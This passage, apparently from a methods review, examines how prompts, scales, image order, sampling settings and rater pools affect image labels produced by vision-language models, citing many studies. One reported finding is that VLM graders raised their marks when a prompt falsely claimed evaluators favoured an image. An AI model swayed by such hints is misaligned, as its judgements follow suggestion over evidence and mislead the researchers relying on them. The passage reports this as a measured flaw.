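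Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect shared errors from the models' internal activity. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time on the kinds of statement it was trained on, and 64% to 66% of the time on new kinds, compared with 50% for guessing. It was trained on statements already known to be true or false, so using it for a subjective attribute would require human ratings of that attribute.

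## How the prompt and the question format change the labels

Two researchers can give the same images to the same VLM and get different labels, because the labels also depend on the wording of the request, the rating scale, the number and order of images shown at once, any worked examples, the sampling settings and the model version. Researchers choose all of these before labeling begins, some by leaving a default in place.

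### Wording

*It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single instruction can change labels. Thirteen VLMs labelled 200 English sentences, each containing a phrase such as "kicked the bucket", on a four-step scale from fully figurative to fully literal. The task was text annotation, but some requests included a picture that the VLM was supposed to ignore. Deleting the paragraph that told it to ignore the picture, while keeping the picture, changed 11.6% of the labels. Adding a picture to a text-only request changed about 20%, whether the picture fitted the sentence or contradicted it.

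Agreement with the human majority was 54.4% without a picture, 53.7% with a fitting one and 54.7% with a misleading one. The VLMs got about the same number of sentences wrong each time, but different ones, so a researcher who looked only at overall agreement would have missed the change.

The evidence on image ratings looks more reassuring. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) had VLMs predict how strongly 1,676 pictures would evoke emotions such as fear or disgust in an average viewer. They wrote 13 variants of the prompt, each changing one feature, and ran them on two open models. Between the best and worst prompts, the correlation with people's mean ratings differed by at most 0.027, and the average error by at most 0.34 points on seven- or nine-point scales. So the choice among these prompts matters little for ranking pictures by the emotion they evoke,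 at least with those two models. But these figures, like Omar and colleagues' agreement rates, summarize many pictures and don't show how many individual ratings changed.

All 13 variants asked for the same thing. Wording matters far more when it changes the criterion, as it did for GPT-5.4 in Valjakka and colleagues' study, or when it hints at the answer. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) had five VLM graders, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, mark edited photographs from 1 to 10. A false statement that most evaluators favoured the picture raised the marks of all five. When the graders compared two edits, every grader's agreement with people fell if the prompt falsely said that most evaluators favoured the edit people had rejected, and rose if it said they favoured the edit people had chosen. The graders had not become better at judging edits in either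 case.

A VLM may hold much the same information about an image however the researcher phrases the question. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) tested this on a small Qwen model by training simple classifiers to read aesthetic attributes from its internal activity. Changing the instruction did not significantly change how well the classifiers performed. But researchers usually take labels from the model's written answers, which the test did not cover.

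### A prompt rewritten to look more like people

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked VLMs how similar the two rocks in a pair looked. Their 360 photographs make 64,620 pairs, and they compared the models' ratings with existing human ones. Their first prompt asked only for a number from 1 (most dissimilar) to 9 (most similar). GPT-4o's ratings were more concentrated at the low end of the scale than people's.

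They therefore wrote a second prompt instructing GPT-4o to use the full range, to "err on the side of using the middle of the scale" when unsure, and to keep 1 and 2 for rocks that differed in every meaningful way. They also told it that most ratings should fall in the middle. GPT-4o then used more of the scale, but its ratings still weren't distributed like people's.

The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.923. Sanders and colleagues used only the order of the ratings in each set to build a map that places similar rocks close together, and the two maps were nearly identical. In predicting how people sort rocks into categories, the first map explained 89.1% of the variation and the second 89.5%.

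Rewriting the prompt was harmless here because the conclusion did not depend on it. Readers can check this because the paper gives both prompts and both results, and it calls the second prompt exploratory. The rewriting would have been a problem if the researchers had then reported how closely GPT-4o's average rating matched people's on the same pairs, because telling a model that most ratings belong in the middle gives it information about how people answered, not about rocks.

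The reason for changing a prompt also affects how to interpret later agreement with human ratings. Valjakka and colleagues corrected a prompt that described the wrong criterion, a mistake that a careful reader could have found without seeing any results. The first rock prompt has no obvious mistake, and its problem became apparent only from the human ratings, so any later agreement with those ratings would partly measure how well the prompt was tuned to them.

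### Scales, examples and settings

The grading scale can affect the scores a model gives. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six language models score 5,497 text items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, then converted the scores to a common range, so that 3 out of 5 equalled 60 out of 100. Each model's scores matched well across scales for fairly objective questions, such as whether two sentences mean the same, but much less well for the quality of summaries and chatbot answers, the most subjective tasks. Some of the mismatch is probably random, because the models ran at temperature 1 and might have changed their scores on the same scale too.

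Twelve graduate students also scored 150 of the items on all three scales. The models agreed with the students most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. All three scales allowed fractions, so the shorter scale did not require coarser scores. A 0–5 scale is a sensible first choice for image ratings, but the best scale varied between tasks, so it is still worth testing the others.

Worked examples are another way to fix the scale. A VLM that has seen one photograph rated 2 and another rated 6 can rate new photographs by comparison with them. If the photograph rated 6 were duller, the model might rate everything afterwards higher. Images shown in the prompt can't also serve as a fair test, so using them as examples leaves fewer human-rated images for testing.

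Sampling settings affect how much a model's answers vary when the input stays the same. Researchers often set the temperature to 0 and assume that the labels will repeat, but some providers don't let users change it. Huang and colleagues requested temperature 0 wherever they could, then had their graders mark 200 unaltered edits a second time. On average, Kimi K2.5's marks changed by about 0.2 points out of 10, GPT-5.5's by about 1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by roughly 1.3 to 1.5. The difference between a single 6 and a single 7 from Gemini would therefore mostly reflect noise.

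Averaging several answers can give a finer rating than a single whole number. Nowicki and colleagues averaged 50 answers per rating, sampled at temperature 0.5. Sanders and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's 20 most likely answers, weighted by their probabilities, which can give 4.4 where a single answer would be 4. They couldn't get the probabilities for their other models and used one whole number per rating, so comparing those models with GPT-4o also compares two ways of turning answers into ratings.

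The model version can determine which images get labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to label 88 of the pictures in Nowicki and colleagues' study and GPT-4.1 refused 34, while three newer models from the same companies refused none. The researchers think the refused pictures were probably the more intense ones. If so, a reference set built with the older models would have too few of the pictures that evoke the strongest reactions.

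### One image, two images or a list

A VLM that rates images one at a time can't be influenced by their order, but it often gives similar images the same score. Comparing images side by side separates them better but makes the answer depend on their order. GPT-4o habitually chose the second image in 36% of Abdullahu and Grabner's pairs. Order also affects newer models. In Huang and colleagues' tests, swapping two edits reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5's verdicts, compared with 10.5% when the question was repeated unchanged. For text, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that a swap changed the winning summary in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model.

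A grader that is stable in one question format isn't necessarily stable in another. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most stable of Huang and colleagues' five graders when the order of a pair changed, but the least stable when it gave marks.

Lists add a further problem, because the other images in the request can change which one wins. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave five open VLMs the three generated images that people had ranked highest for a prompt, plus a fourth that the same VLM had already judged worse than the top two. For each set of three, they tried up to fifty such fourth images, one at a time. The winner changed with the choice of fourth image in 34% to 46% of sets, depending on the VLM, although the fourth image almost never won. When the fifty were near-identical copies of one worse image, the winner changed in 9% to 18% of sets. These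 rates come from trying many images per set, and a single worse image changed the winner only about as often as a plain grey square did.

When Chang and colleagues shuffled eight images in a list, Qwen3-VL-8B picked a different winner in 62.5% of groups. Averaging its answers over eight orders reduced the share to 25%.

Their own remedy is to show only two images at a time, in both orders, and add up the results. Suppose the VLM favours image X over image Y by an amount d, and favours whichever image comes first by an amount b. Both amounts are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. Then

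X shown first: d + b
X shown second: d − b
sum: 2d

Summing the results from both orders cancels the advantage of coming first. If the researcher keeps only the winner of each comparison, each image wins once whenever that advantage (b) is larger than the difference between the images (d), and the pair ends in a tie. This happened to 45% of the pairs among the three leading images with Qwen3-VL-8B. The sum still gives an answer for these pairs, so the researcher doesn't have to discard them, as Abdullahu and Grabner did.

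Chang and colleagues checked the method against human ratings of nine images per prompt. They took the gap in human ratings between the best image and a random one, and measured how much of it each method's pick recovered. Summed pairs recovered 38%, single ratings 31% and one list 28%. Even summed pairs left most of the gap, though some of that is noise because each image had only three human ratings. Summed pairs also take 56 requests to compare eight images, where a list takes one, and they need the answer probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

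### Keeping only the choices that survive reordering

A cheaper and more common remedy is to keep a choice only if it stays the same in every order. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) tested which choices this filter keeps and which it discards. The test used 300 prompts about everyday life in ten countries, with three or four generated images for each. People had rated how well each image matched its prompt, from 0 to 1. The VLM picked the best image for each prompt three times, with the images in a different order each time.

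Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, barely beat chance. With the images in the first order, its picks had a mean human rating of 0.770, compared with 0.730 for a random pick and 0.929 for the best available. Picking the image whose CLIP features best matched the prompt gave 0.799. Qwen3-VL-4B chose the first image in 48.8% of its answers, where an even spread would give 27.8%. Replacing the letters A to D with arbitrary codes, or asking for only a choice instead of a full ranking, did little to change that preference.

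Seo repeated the test with the larger Qwen3-VL-8B. In the table, gain is the mean rating of the chosen images minus that of a random pick from the same images.

| | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that chose the first image | 48.8% | 27.3% |
| Prompts on which the choice changed with the order | 59.7% | 43.0% |
| Gain, all prompts | 0.039 | 0.097 |
| Gain, same choice in every order | 0.141 | about 0.12 |
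| Gain, all other prompts | −0.030 | 0.068 |

The 8B model's gain of 0.12 follows from the other figures in its column.

The filter worked well for the small model. A model that chooses by position picks a different image each time the order rotates, so its choices can never be unanimous. On the prompts that the filter rejected, the small model did worse than chance. The larger model had almost no preference for the first position. Its choices still changed with the order on 43% of prompts, but they were better than chance on those prompts too, so the filter mostly discarded useful labels.

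Agreement between two models was a worse filter. SmolVLM2, an even smaller VLM, chose one of the first two positions 93% of the time. On the 59 prompts where it agreed with Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen's choices were worse than random picks, because both models favoured early positions whatever the images showed.

Filtering also changes the benchmark. Images with stable labels may be the ones that are easy to tell apart, and a reference set made only of those doesn't measure which scored model is better on the rest. Taking the majority choice over the three orders keeps every prompt and raised the small model's gain from 0.039 to 0.065.

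### "LLM hacking"

The choice of prompt and question format matters most when a researcher can see the result before settling on one. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much damage such choices could do in text annotation. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets with 18 language models and five to seven prompts per task, at temperature 0. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once on human labels and once on each set of model labels.

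When there was no true difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one in 94.4% of cases. When there was a true difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and some combination reversed it in 68.3%. These feasibility rates measure how often someone could get a wrong result by trying every combination and keeping the convenient one. They don't measure how often an honest researcher goes wrong.

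The same study also reports the second quantity, averaged over prompts for each model. The two quantities compare as follows for GPT-4o, one of the best models.

| Wrong conclusion | Some combination reaches it | GPT-4o reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| A difference where there is none | 94.4% | 26.3% |
| No difference where there is one | 98.1% | 31.7% |
| A true difference reversed | 68.3% | 4.3% |

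Feasibility is high partly because eighteen models and five prompts give 90 combinations to try. Ninety independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The combinations here aren't independent, since they label the same texts, but the calculation shows why 94.4% is a poor guide to any single analysis. The 26% false positive rate in the right-hand column is more worrying for ordinary research, because it is about five times the expected 5%.

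With only the seven best models, it was still possible to find a false difference in 69.7% of cases and to miss a true one in 68.1%. A correct conclusion was also possible in 99.2% of cases without a true difference and 96.2% of cases with one, but this doesn't help a researcher who has no human labels to identify it.

"True" here means what the human labels showed. If a difference narrowly missed significance with those labels, it counts as no difference, and a model whose labels showed a significant difference would be marked wrong. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, though the researchers' estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

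Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that their statistical model explained. Prompts may still matter, because the statistical model explained only 15% of the total variation and its prompt variables recorded only whether a prompt was detailed and whether it contained examples. It would miss any effect of the exact wording, and the benefit of a prompt that improved the labels would be counted under label accuracy. Prompts with examples and detailed instructions had a somewhat lower risk of error.

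Nobody has repeated the experiment with image labels, but benchmarks offer the same opportunity. A researcher who tries three VLMs with five prompts each has 15 sets of reference labels, and could report only a set that ranks the new vision model first.

### Prompt variation as measurement error

It helps to treat the prompt as part of the measuring instrument. The label that image i gets with prompt p is then

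label = vᵢ + bₚ + eᵢₚ

where vᵢ is the image's average label over all reasonable prompts, bₚ is the amount by which prompt p raises or lowers every label, and eᵢₚ is whatever that prompt does to that image in particular. GPT-4o's low ratings for the rocks were largely a matter of b, which leaves the order of the images alone. The 20% of labels that changed in Omar and colleagues' study, while overall agreement stayed flat, were largely a matter of e.

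Rerunning the same prompt at temperature 0 reproduces e, so a repeat test won't reveal it. Comparing several prompts will, and averaging their ratings shrinks it. If the two rock prompts had errors of equal size, their correlation of 0.923 implies that about 8% of the variance in a rating came from e. Averaging five such prompts would bring that below 2%. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study in which VLMs rated words shown with pictures, averages over five prompts. It also tested several wordings of an added instruction about irrelevant pictures. On average, they improved the ratings of abstract words and worsened those of concrete ones, which a test of one wording on one kind of word could have missed.

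No number of prompts corrects v itself, because averaging leaves any error that all the prompts share.

Researchers who fix the prompt, model and settings in advance, ideally in a public registration, can't choose them by their results. But the prompt may still be badly worded, and they may discover this only afterwards. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering several combinations and reporting the results for all of them. A ranking of vision models that holds across every registered prompt and labelling model is much harder to manufacture, although VLMs that share an error will agree on the wrong order. Omar and colleagues ask that anyone who reports that a model can replace human annotators state the prompt and any irrelevant context included with it.

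Researchers can tune a prompt on one set of human-rated images and measure agreement on another. Using the same images for both can overstate agreement, even unintentionally. Suppose ten prompts would each agree with people on 70% of all images, and a researcher tests them on 100. Each score would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so if the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the ten would score around 77%. Prompts for the same VLM make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. On 100 new images, the winning prompt would have an expected score of 70%.

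The second set is a fair test only if nobody uses it to choose the prompt. If a researcher sees a poor result, rewrites the prompt and tests on the same set again, the set has become tuning data. A new model version also needs a new check, since Seo's filter was helpful with one size of a VLM and wasteful with another size of the same VLM.

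## Whose judgement the labels represent

Averaging over several prompts makes a VLM's rating steadier but doesn't determine whose response it predicts. If a VLM gives a photograph 7 out of 10 for beauty, the rating predicts the response of some group of viewers, whether or not the prompt names one. The researcher may have meant people in general, but the VLM's answer reflects the people who wrote the captions, comments and ratings in its training data, and they may not be representative.

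For most VLMs, nobody outside the company can find out who those people were. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is an exception. It is not a VLM but a small network that turns an image's CLIP features into a beauty score. Researchers use it for the same job, scoring generated pictures, and have also used it to choose training images for generators such as Stable Diffusion. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced its training ratings to three sources. About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography contest site, whose members voted on them between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, of whom the 50 most active supplied 87% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the rest. The founder of LAION, the non-profit behind the predictor, built it alone and decided by his own taste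 how much weight to give each source.

Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, a common threshold for a high-quality image. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's African, Egyptian, Islamic or Greek and Roman collections. Format explains part of this, because the predictor also gave low scores to photographs of European objects. Only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative art reached the threshold. Format matters less when comparing painters. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted French city scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso. The scores may fairly predict what contest photographers like, but a reader can't tell from a score alone that it reflects their taste.

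### How far rater pools disagree

The choice of audience matters only if other audiences would answer differently. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, tested whether they do when judging harm in generated images. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. The raters rated the harmfulness of 1,000 pictures, each shown with its prompt, on a five-point scale. Agreement among all raters was 0.24, where 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers had favoured pictures that trained safety raters disagreed about.

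Differences between broad groups were modest. When a random woman and a random man rated the same picture, the probability that the woman gave the higher harm score was 0.55. For Black and White raters, the figure was 0.57. Small differences can still change verdicts near a threshold. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each panel's scores into a verdict of safe or unsafe. Of the 450 pictures that tested for bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other raters passed. A benchmark with one label per picture would give these pictures whichever verdict its own raters reached.

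Groups can disagree much more about a single image. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes an image generated from the prompt "A person with schizophrenia". Young Latinx men and two groups of South Asian men rated it mostly not harmful, while six other groups, including young Black men and older White men, rated it completely harmful. Groups also differ in how safe they think streets look. *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* (2025), which collected ratings from 1,000 people on five continents, cites earlier work in which women perceived streets with low overall safety scores as less safe than men did.

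### A benchmark that splits two pools

In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested what VLMs do when two pools disagree. Each of the 626 items in their benchmark, VOIR DIRE, asks for a judgement from 1 to 5 about a generated picture of food, clothing, people or architecture. Half the pictures show American subjects and half show mainland Chinese ones, in matched pairs such as a celebratory meal in each country. One generator made them all with the same settings, so that the two halves would not differ in photographic quality.

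The researchers wanted questions on which both answers were defensible. Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, for example, while people in mainland China often see it as fresh and reliable. Five annotators from each culture rated every item. Annotators within each pool agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the US pool and 0.74 for the Chinese pool. The two pools' consensus ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by an average of 1.77 points on a five-point scale. Both pools placed the pictures in the right culture, so they disagreed about how good or appropriate things looked, not about what they were.

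The negative correlation is specific to these items and doesn't describe the two countries in general. The researchers had looked for questions that would divide people, and 360 of the 626 items did. The correlation is negative mainly because each pool preferred its own culture's half of the benchmark. On average, the US pool rated American pictures 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, and the Chinese pool rated Chinese pictures 0.85 points higher than American ones. Within a single type of item, such as Chinese food, the correlation between the pools was positive, ranging from 0.04 to 0.39.

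Six VLMs answered the same questions. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout come from US developers, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash from Chinese ones. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL-Flash date from 2025, and the other four from 2026. The table gives the average distance between ratings, in points, over all the prompts the researchers tried.

| | American pictures | Chinese pictures |
|---|---|---|
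| VLMs and the US pool | 0.87 | 1.83 |
| VLMs and the Chinese pool | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| US pool and Chinese pool | 1.38 | 2.16 |

On American pictures, the VLMs were slightly closer to the US annotators. On Chinese pictures, they were much closer to the Chinese annotators, whichever country the developer came from. A researcher with only Chinese annotators would therefore have found the VLMs fairly accurate on both halves of the benchmark, while one with only US annotators would have found them badly wrong on the Chinese half.

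### Why avoiding low ratings favours one pool

Depending on the model, only 6% to 16% of the VLMs' ratings were a 1 or a 2. On the 213 items that the US pool had rated 2 or lower, the VLMs gave a 1 or a 2 only 10% to 24% of the time.

Suppose the US pool gives a dish an average of 2 and the Chinese pool gives it 4. A VLM that seldom goes below 3 rates it 3.8, which is 1.8 points from the US average and 0.2 from the Chinese one. The VLM appears to share Chinese taste, but so would a program that answered 4 to everything. The VLMs' ratings were nearly that uniform, averaging only 0.16 points higher for American pictures than for Chinese ones.

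This effect, which Lee and colleagues call a positivity floor, makes VLMs look closer to whichever pool rates the disputed items more generously. In VOIR DIRE that was mostly the Chinese pool. On a benchmark full of things that Americans like and Chinese viewers don't, the same VLMs would look closer to the American pool.

The researchers then used prompts to try to move the VLMs' ratings towards one pool or the other. Some prompts told the model that it was a typical American or a typical Chinese person. Others also gave it the annotators' age range, 24 to 30, and the social media they used. The researchers placed each VLM on a line from −1, the Chinese consensus, to +1, the US consensus. On Chinese pictures, the VLMs' average position was −0.35 over all prompts and −0.20 under an American persona. Only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint, reaching +0.13. Even the best combination of model,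 prompt and language, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, missed the US pool's ratings of Chinese pictures by 1.26 points on average.

Example ratings did not help either. Before each question, the researchers showed the VLM five other pictures with human ratings, one at each level from 1 to 5. The share of 1s and 2s on Chinese pictures stayed at 11% to 13%, while the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. The VLMs moved further towards the Chinese pool, to between −0.40 and −0.44, and American and Chinese example ratings had almost the same effect.

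Lee and colleagues conclude that the VLMs have two faults, one in how they use the scale and another in which culture's norms they follow by default. The evidence for the second is weaker. Even with the strongest American persona, the VLMs gave a 1 or a 2 to only 22% to 27% of the items that the US pool had rated that low. The floor on their ratings was therefore still mostly in place and could account for the remaining tilt. The US-built models also leaned towards the Chinese pool on Chinese pictures, which a floor explains more easily than inherited norms do. A researcher could separate the two explanations by stretching each VLM's ratings over the whole scale before comparing them with each pool.

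The researchers recruited only five annotators for each pool, through university social media groups. The annotators were aged 24 to 30 and knew both cultures well. Such a group can agree closely without representing a country. The researchers expect the pools would have disagreed more if the annotators had known only one culture. When they repeated the test with 60 real photographs, the correlation between the pools' ratings was 0.06, the same as for the matching generated pictures. The VLMs again leaned towards the Chinese pool on Chinese subjects, but less strongly (0.18 points, compared with 0.44).

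### Do personas bring back the missing viewers?

If a VLM could answer as any kind of viewer, a researcher could get separate labels for each pool without recruiting anyone. The usual method is a persona prompt. In *AesBiasBench* (2025), the prompt opens with "As a [demographic], please" and the rest of the wording stays fixed, so any change in the label comes from the description of the viewer. Such changes are easy to produce. GPT-4o gave the same answers under eight personas in Abdullahu and Grabner's experiment, but probably because of how the researchers filtered the pairs. It is harder to show that the changes match real differences between those kinds of viewers.

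Rastogi and colleagues gave a small Gemma model the same instructions as their human raters. Its Kendall correlation with the raters was 0.02 when the prompt didn't describe a viewer and about 0.23 when it did. The correlation with a description was similar for every group, from 0.22 to 0.25, so any description may simply have made the model use the scale more sensibly. The comparison can't show whether a prompt describing Black women fits Black women's ratings better than it fits other people's.

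Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, designed their tests to separate these explanations. They used three image datasets in which each rating comes with a profile of the rater: PARA and EVA, which contain photographs, and LAPIS, which contains paintings. They turned each profile into a short persona with details such as age, education and interest in art. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small VLM from 2024, then answered once in place of each real rater. They also had it rate every image the same number of times with no persona, as a typical viewer would.

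The raw ratings were poor, since the VLM gave a single value for 34% to 56% of its answers, and every persona gave the same score on roughly half the photographs. The researchers therefore calibrated both sets of labels with human ratings. They used half the images to fit a curve that converts each VLM score to the human rating it usually goes with, then applied it to the other half. The table shows the average error in predicting an image's mean rating, as a fraction of the scale.

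| | Personas, raw | Personas, calibrated | No persona, calibrated | Always guessing the mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (PARA) | 0.182 | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.103 |
| Photographs (EVA) | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.081 |
| Paintings (LAPIS) | 0.161 | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.105 |

Before calibration, the simulated audience did worse than a program that gave every image the same rating, so most of its later accuracy came from the human ratings. The prompt without a persona was slightly more accurate on both sets of photographs, while the persona prompt was more accurate on paintings, by 0.0065. The researchers could not attribute that gain to the descriptions of viewers in the persona prompt, because the two prompts also differed in other ways and the wording for paintings differed from the wording for photographs.

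An average rating doesn't need personas, so a fairer test is whether they predict differences between groups. For each image, the researchers took the gap between two groups' mean ratings as the VLM predicted it (p) and as real raters showed it (q), and computed

Σpq / √(Σp² Σq²)

This measure gives credit for predicting a constant gap between groups. If people with a strong interest in art rate every painting 0.10 higher than others do, and the VLM always adds 0.05 for them, it scores a perfect 1, even though its predictions don't show which paintings divide the two groups. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation after subtracting the average gap between each pair of groups. They also scored the predictions against ratings from people whose profiles were not used in the prompts for that image.

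Interest in art gave the best result, at 0.229, but this fell to 0.032 once the researchers removed the constant gap. When they split the real raters into two halves, the remaining gaps in one half did not predict those in the other, so there were no stable differences from painting to painting left for the VLM to capture. It had already captured most of the real pattern, which was that people interested in art rate paintings higher.

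It did much worse on the other attributes. On PARA, the agreement for age was zero, although the real gaps were fairly consistent. On EVA, the predicted gaps ran in the wrong direction. The harshest real raters were amateurs and people aged 21 to 25, while the VLM's ratings rose steadily with age and experience. A simple classifier could still recover the persona's photographic experience from the comments the VLM wrote with its EVA ratings, so comments that fit a persona are poor evidence that the ratings are right.

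Profiles may also contain too little information about taste. In the same data, a regression on a rater's full profile predicted how far that person departed from the average less well than a constant did, while the person's ratings of other images explained 18% to 31% of the departures. All of this comes from one small and fairly old VLM. It always gave its most likely answer, so a shift too small to change that answer would not have shown up.

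### Emotion and age

Studies with larger models have found similar results. Nowicki and colleagues used 480 generated pictures and recorded each rater's age, gender, country and mood at the start of the session. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B predicted the ratings with and without this background. Adding all of it slightly improved predictions on some scales, such as how arousing a picture was, and worsened them on others. Adding only age, gender and country usually lowered agreement with people. For instance, Gemma's agreement on disgust and sadness fell by 0.21 and 0.27 standard deviations on the researchers' measure. They call the test an exploratory pilot because it covered two models and one set of pictures.

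The strongest evidence comes from *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues, 2026). It tested 17 VLMs, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, on 900 photographs that 822 people aged 18 to 74 had rated for either pleasantness or arousal. Each VLM rated every photograph four times, once with no age in the prompt and once each as a young, a middle-aged and an older adult.

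When the prompt gave no age, the VLMs' pleasantness ratings correlated closely with the average viewer's, with a median correlation of 0.891. When told to answer as an older adult, 16 of the 17 VLMs gave lower ratings on average than when told to answer as a young one. Real older raters gave slightly higher ratings than young ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers then tested whether the VLMs could predict which photographs older and younger people see differently. Much of the real age difference depends on how pleasant a photograph is, which a VLM can judge without any knowledge of age, so they removed that part. The VLMs' remaining age differences had a correlation of −0.03 to 0.09 with the human ones, while a perfect model could have reached about 0.6 with ratings this noisy. The VLMs agreed with one another far more, at 0.43 on average, which would have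 looked like confirmation to a researcher who used several of them.

The worst mismatch was on 54 sensitive photographs that people found pleasant, mostly nudes and erotic scenes. The VLMs rated these 0.85 points lower under the older persona than under the young one, whereas real older raters rated them 0.44 points higher than young raters did. Only 25 people aged 60 or over rated pleasantness, so that gap between real raters is uncertain (the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.86), but all 17 VLMs fell below it. The VLMs also mentioned memories in 32% of their descriptions under the older persona and 4% under the young one. Telling the VLM that the viewer was retired, without giving an age, had much the same effect, which suggests it was relying on a stereotype.

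The older persona gave slightly worse predictions of the ratings of people over 60 than no persona, raising the median error from 0.756 to 0.789 points on the seven-point scale. Among three sizes of Qwen3-VL, the largest changed its ratings about ten times as much as the smallest when the persona's age changed, but it did not clearly match real age differences any better.

Telling GPT-5.6 Luna Pro to avoid stereotypes, or having it criticise its own answers, did not improve the match. Giving it human data on real age differences for similar photographs did. On 600 new photographs, the best method that used this data got the direction of the age difference right 85% of the time, compared with 94% for a simple rule that used only the photograph's pleasantness.

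### Where the choice of pool matters less

*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence on the other side. It compared ratings of 102 photographs of faces by 2,513 people with ratings by GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20. The VLMs overrated the faces, averaging 4.71 on a seven-point scale against 3.02 for people, and none ever gave the lowest rating. This looks like the floor that Lee and colleagues found, but it did less harm here because people largely agreed on the order of the faces.

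Three of the four VLMs had a rank correlation of about 0.75 with the average human rating. A typical person's correlation with the average of everyone else was 0.59. The comparison somewhat favors the VLMs because the researchers averaged each VLM's ratings over at least six runs, while each person rated a face once.

The VLMs' attractiveness ratings agreed with people's ratings about equally well across groups defined by sex, age and sexual preference. The rank correlation between an individual's ratings and the VLMs' combined score ranged only from 0.40 to 0.49 across these groups. The groups at the two extremes had 40 and 113 people, so part of that range is noise.

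The data can't show the same for culture, because nobody recorded the raters' ethnicity or background. VOIR DIRE's pools divided along cultural lines. The raters were also mostly young women, and two-thirds of the faces were White. The researchers work for Qoves, which sells personalised beauty advice and so has an interest in whether AI can judge faces.

Even when agreement across raters is similar, human and model labels can differ in the gap between men's and women's scores. Human raters scored male faces 0.65 points below female faces, while the VLMs' gap was 0.1 to 0.2 points. The VLMs would therefore place men higher than people do in a combined ranking of men and women.

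### One average viewer or several pools

The main question is whether the relevant groups of raters rank the images in the same order. If one group rates every photograph half a point higher than another, a vision model's scores have the same rank correlation with both groups' ratings, and the average viewer is a sensible target. Ratings of pleasantness in ordinary photographs seem close to this case, and so do ratings of facial attractiveness, at least among the people Grandas and colleagues studied. The average also has to be stable. In Nowicki and colleagues' data, the mean ratings from two halves of the raters had a correlation of 0.98 for sadness but only 0.69 for how aroused a picture made people feel, so the average viewer's arousal is a less reliable target.

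When pools of raters rank items differently, the average rating may not match any rater's judgement. If one pool rates a dish 2 and another pool of the same size rates it 4, a model that predicts 3 has no error against the average but is one point off from every rater. The mix of raters can also decide which model scores higher. In an invented example, model M matches 80% of the answers from pool A and 60% of those from pool B, while model N matches 66% and 72%.

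| Share of raters from pool A | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74.0% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 70.2% |

M ranks above N if pool A supplies more than about 46% of the raters. In most benchmarks, that share depends on who signed up, not on a deliberate choice. Separate scores for each pool let readers apply the mix that suits their own users, and show that M is the better choice for one group and N for the other. Lee and colleagues likewise recommend reporting a labelling model's agreement with each pool separately and treating the difference as information about the model.

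Separate scores for different groups of raters matter most when a minority of viewers has more at stake. If a benchmark asks whether a generated picture demeans an ethnic group, the majority in a general pool of raters can outvote the people depicted. Separate scores also make sense for food, clothing and other attributes where taste depends on local custom, and for products intended for several countries. For a photo app with users in one country, ratings from a representative sample of those users are enough.

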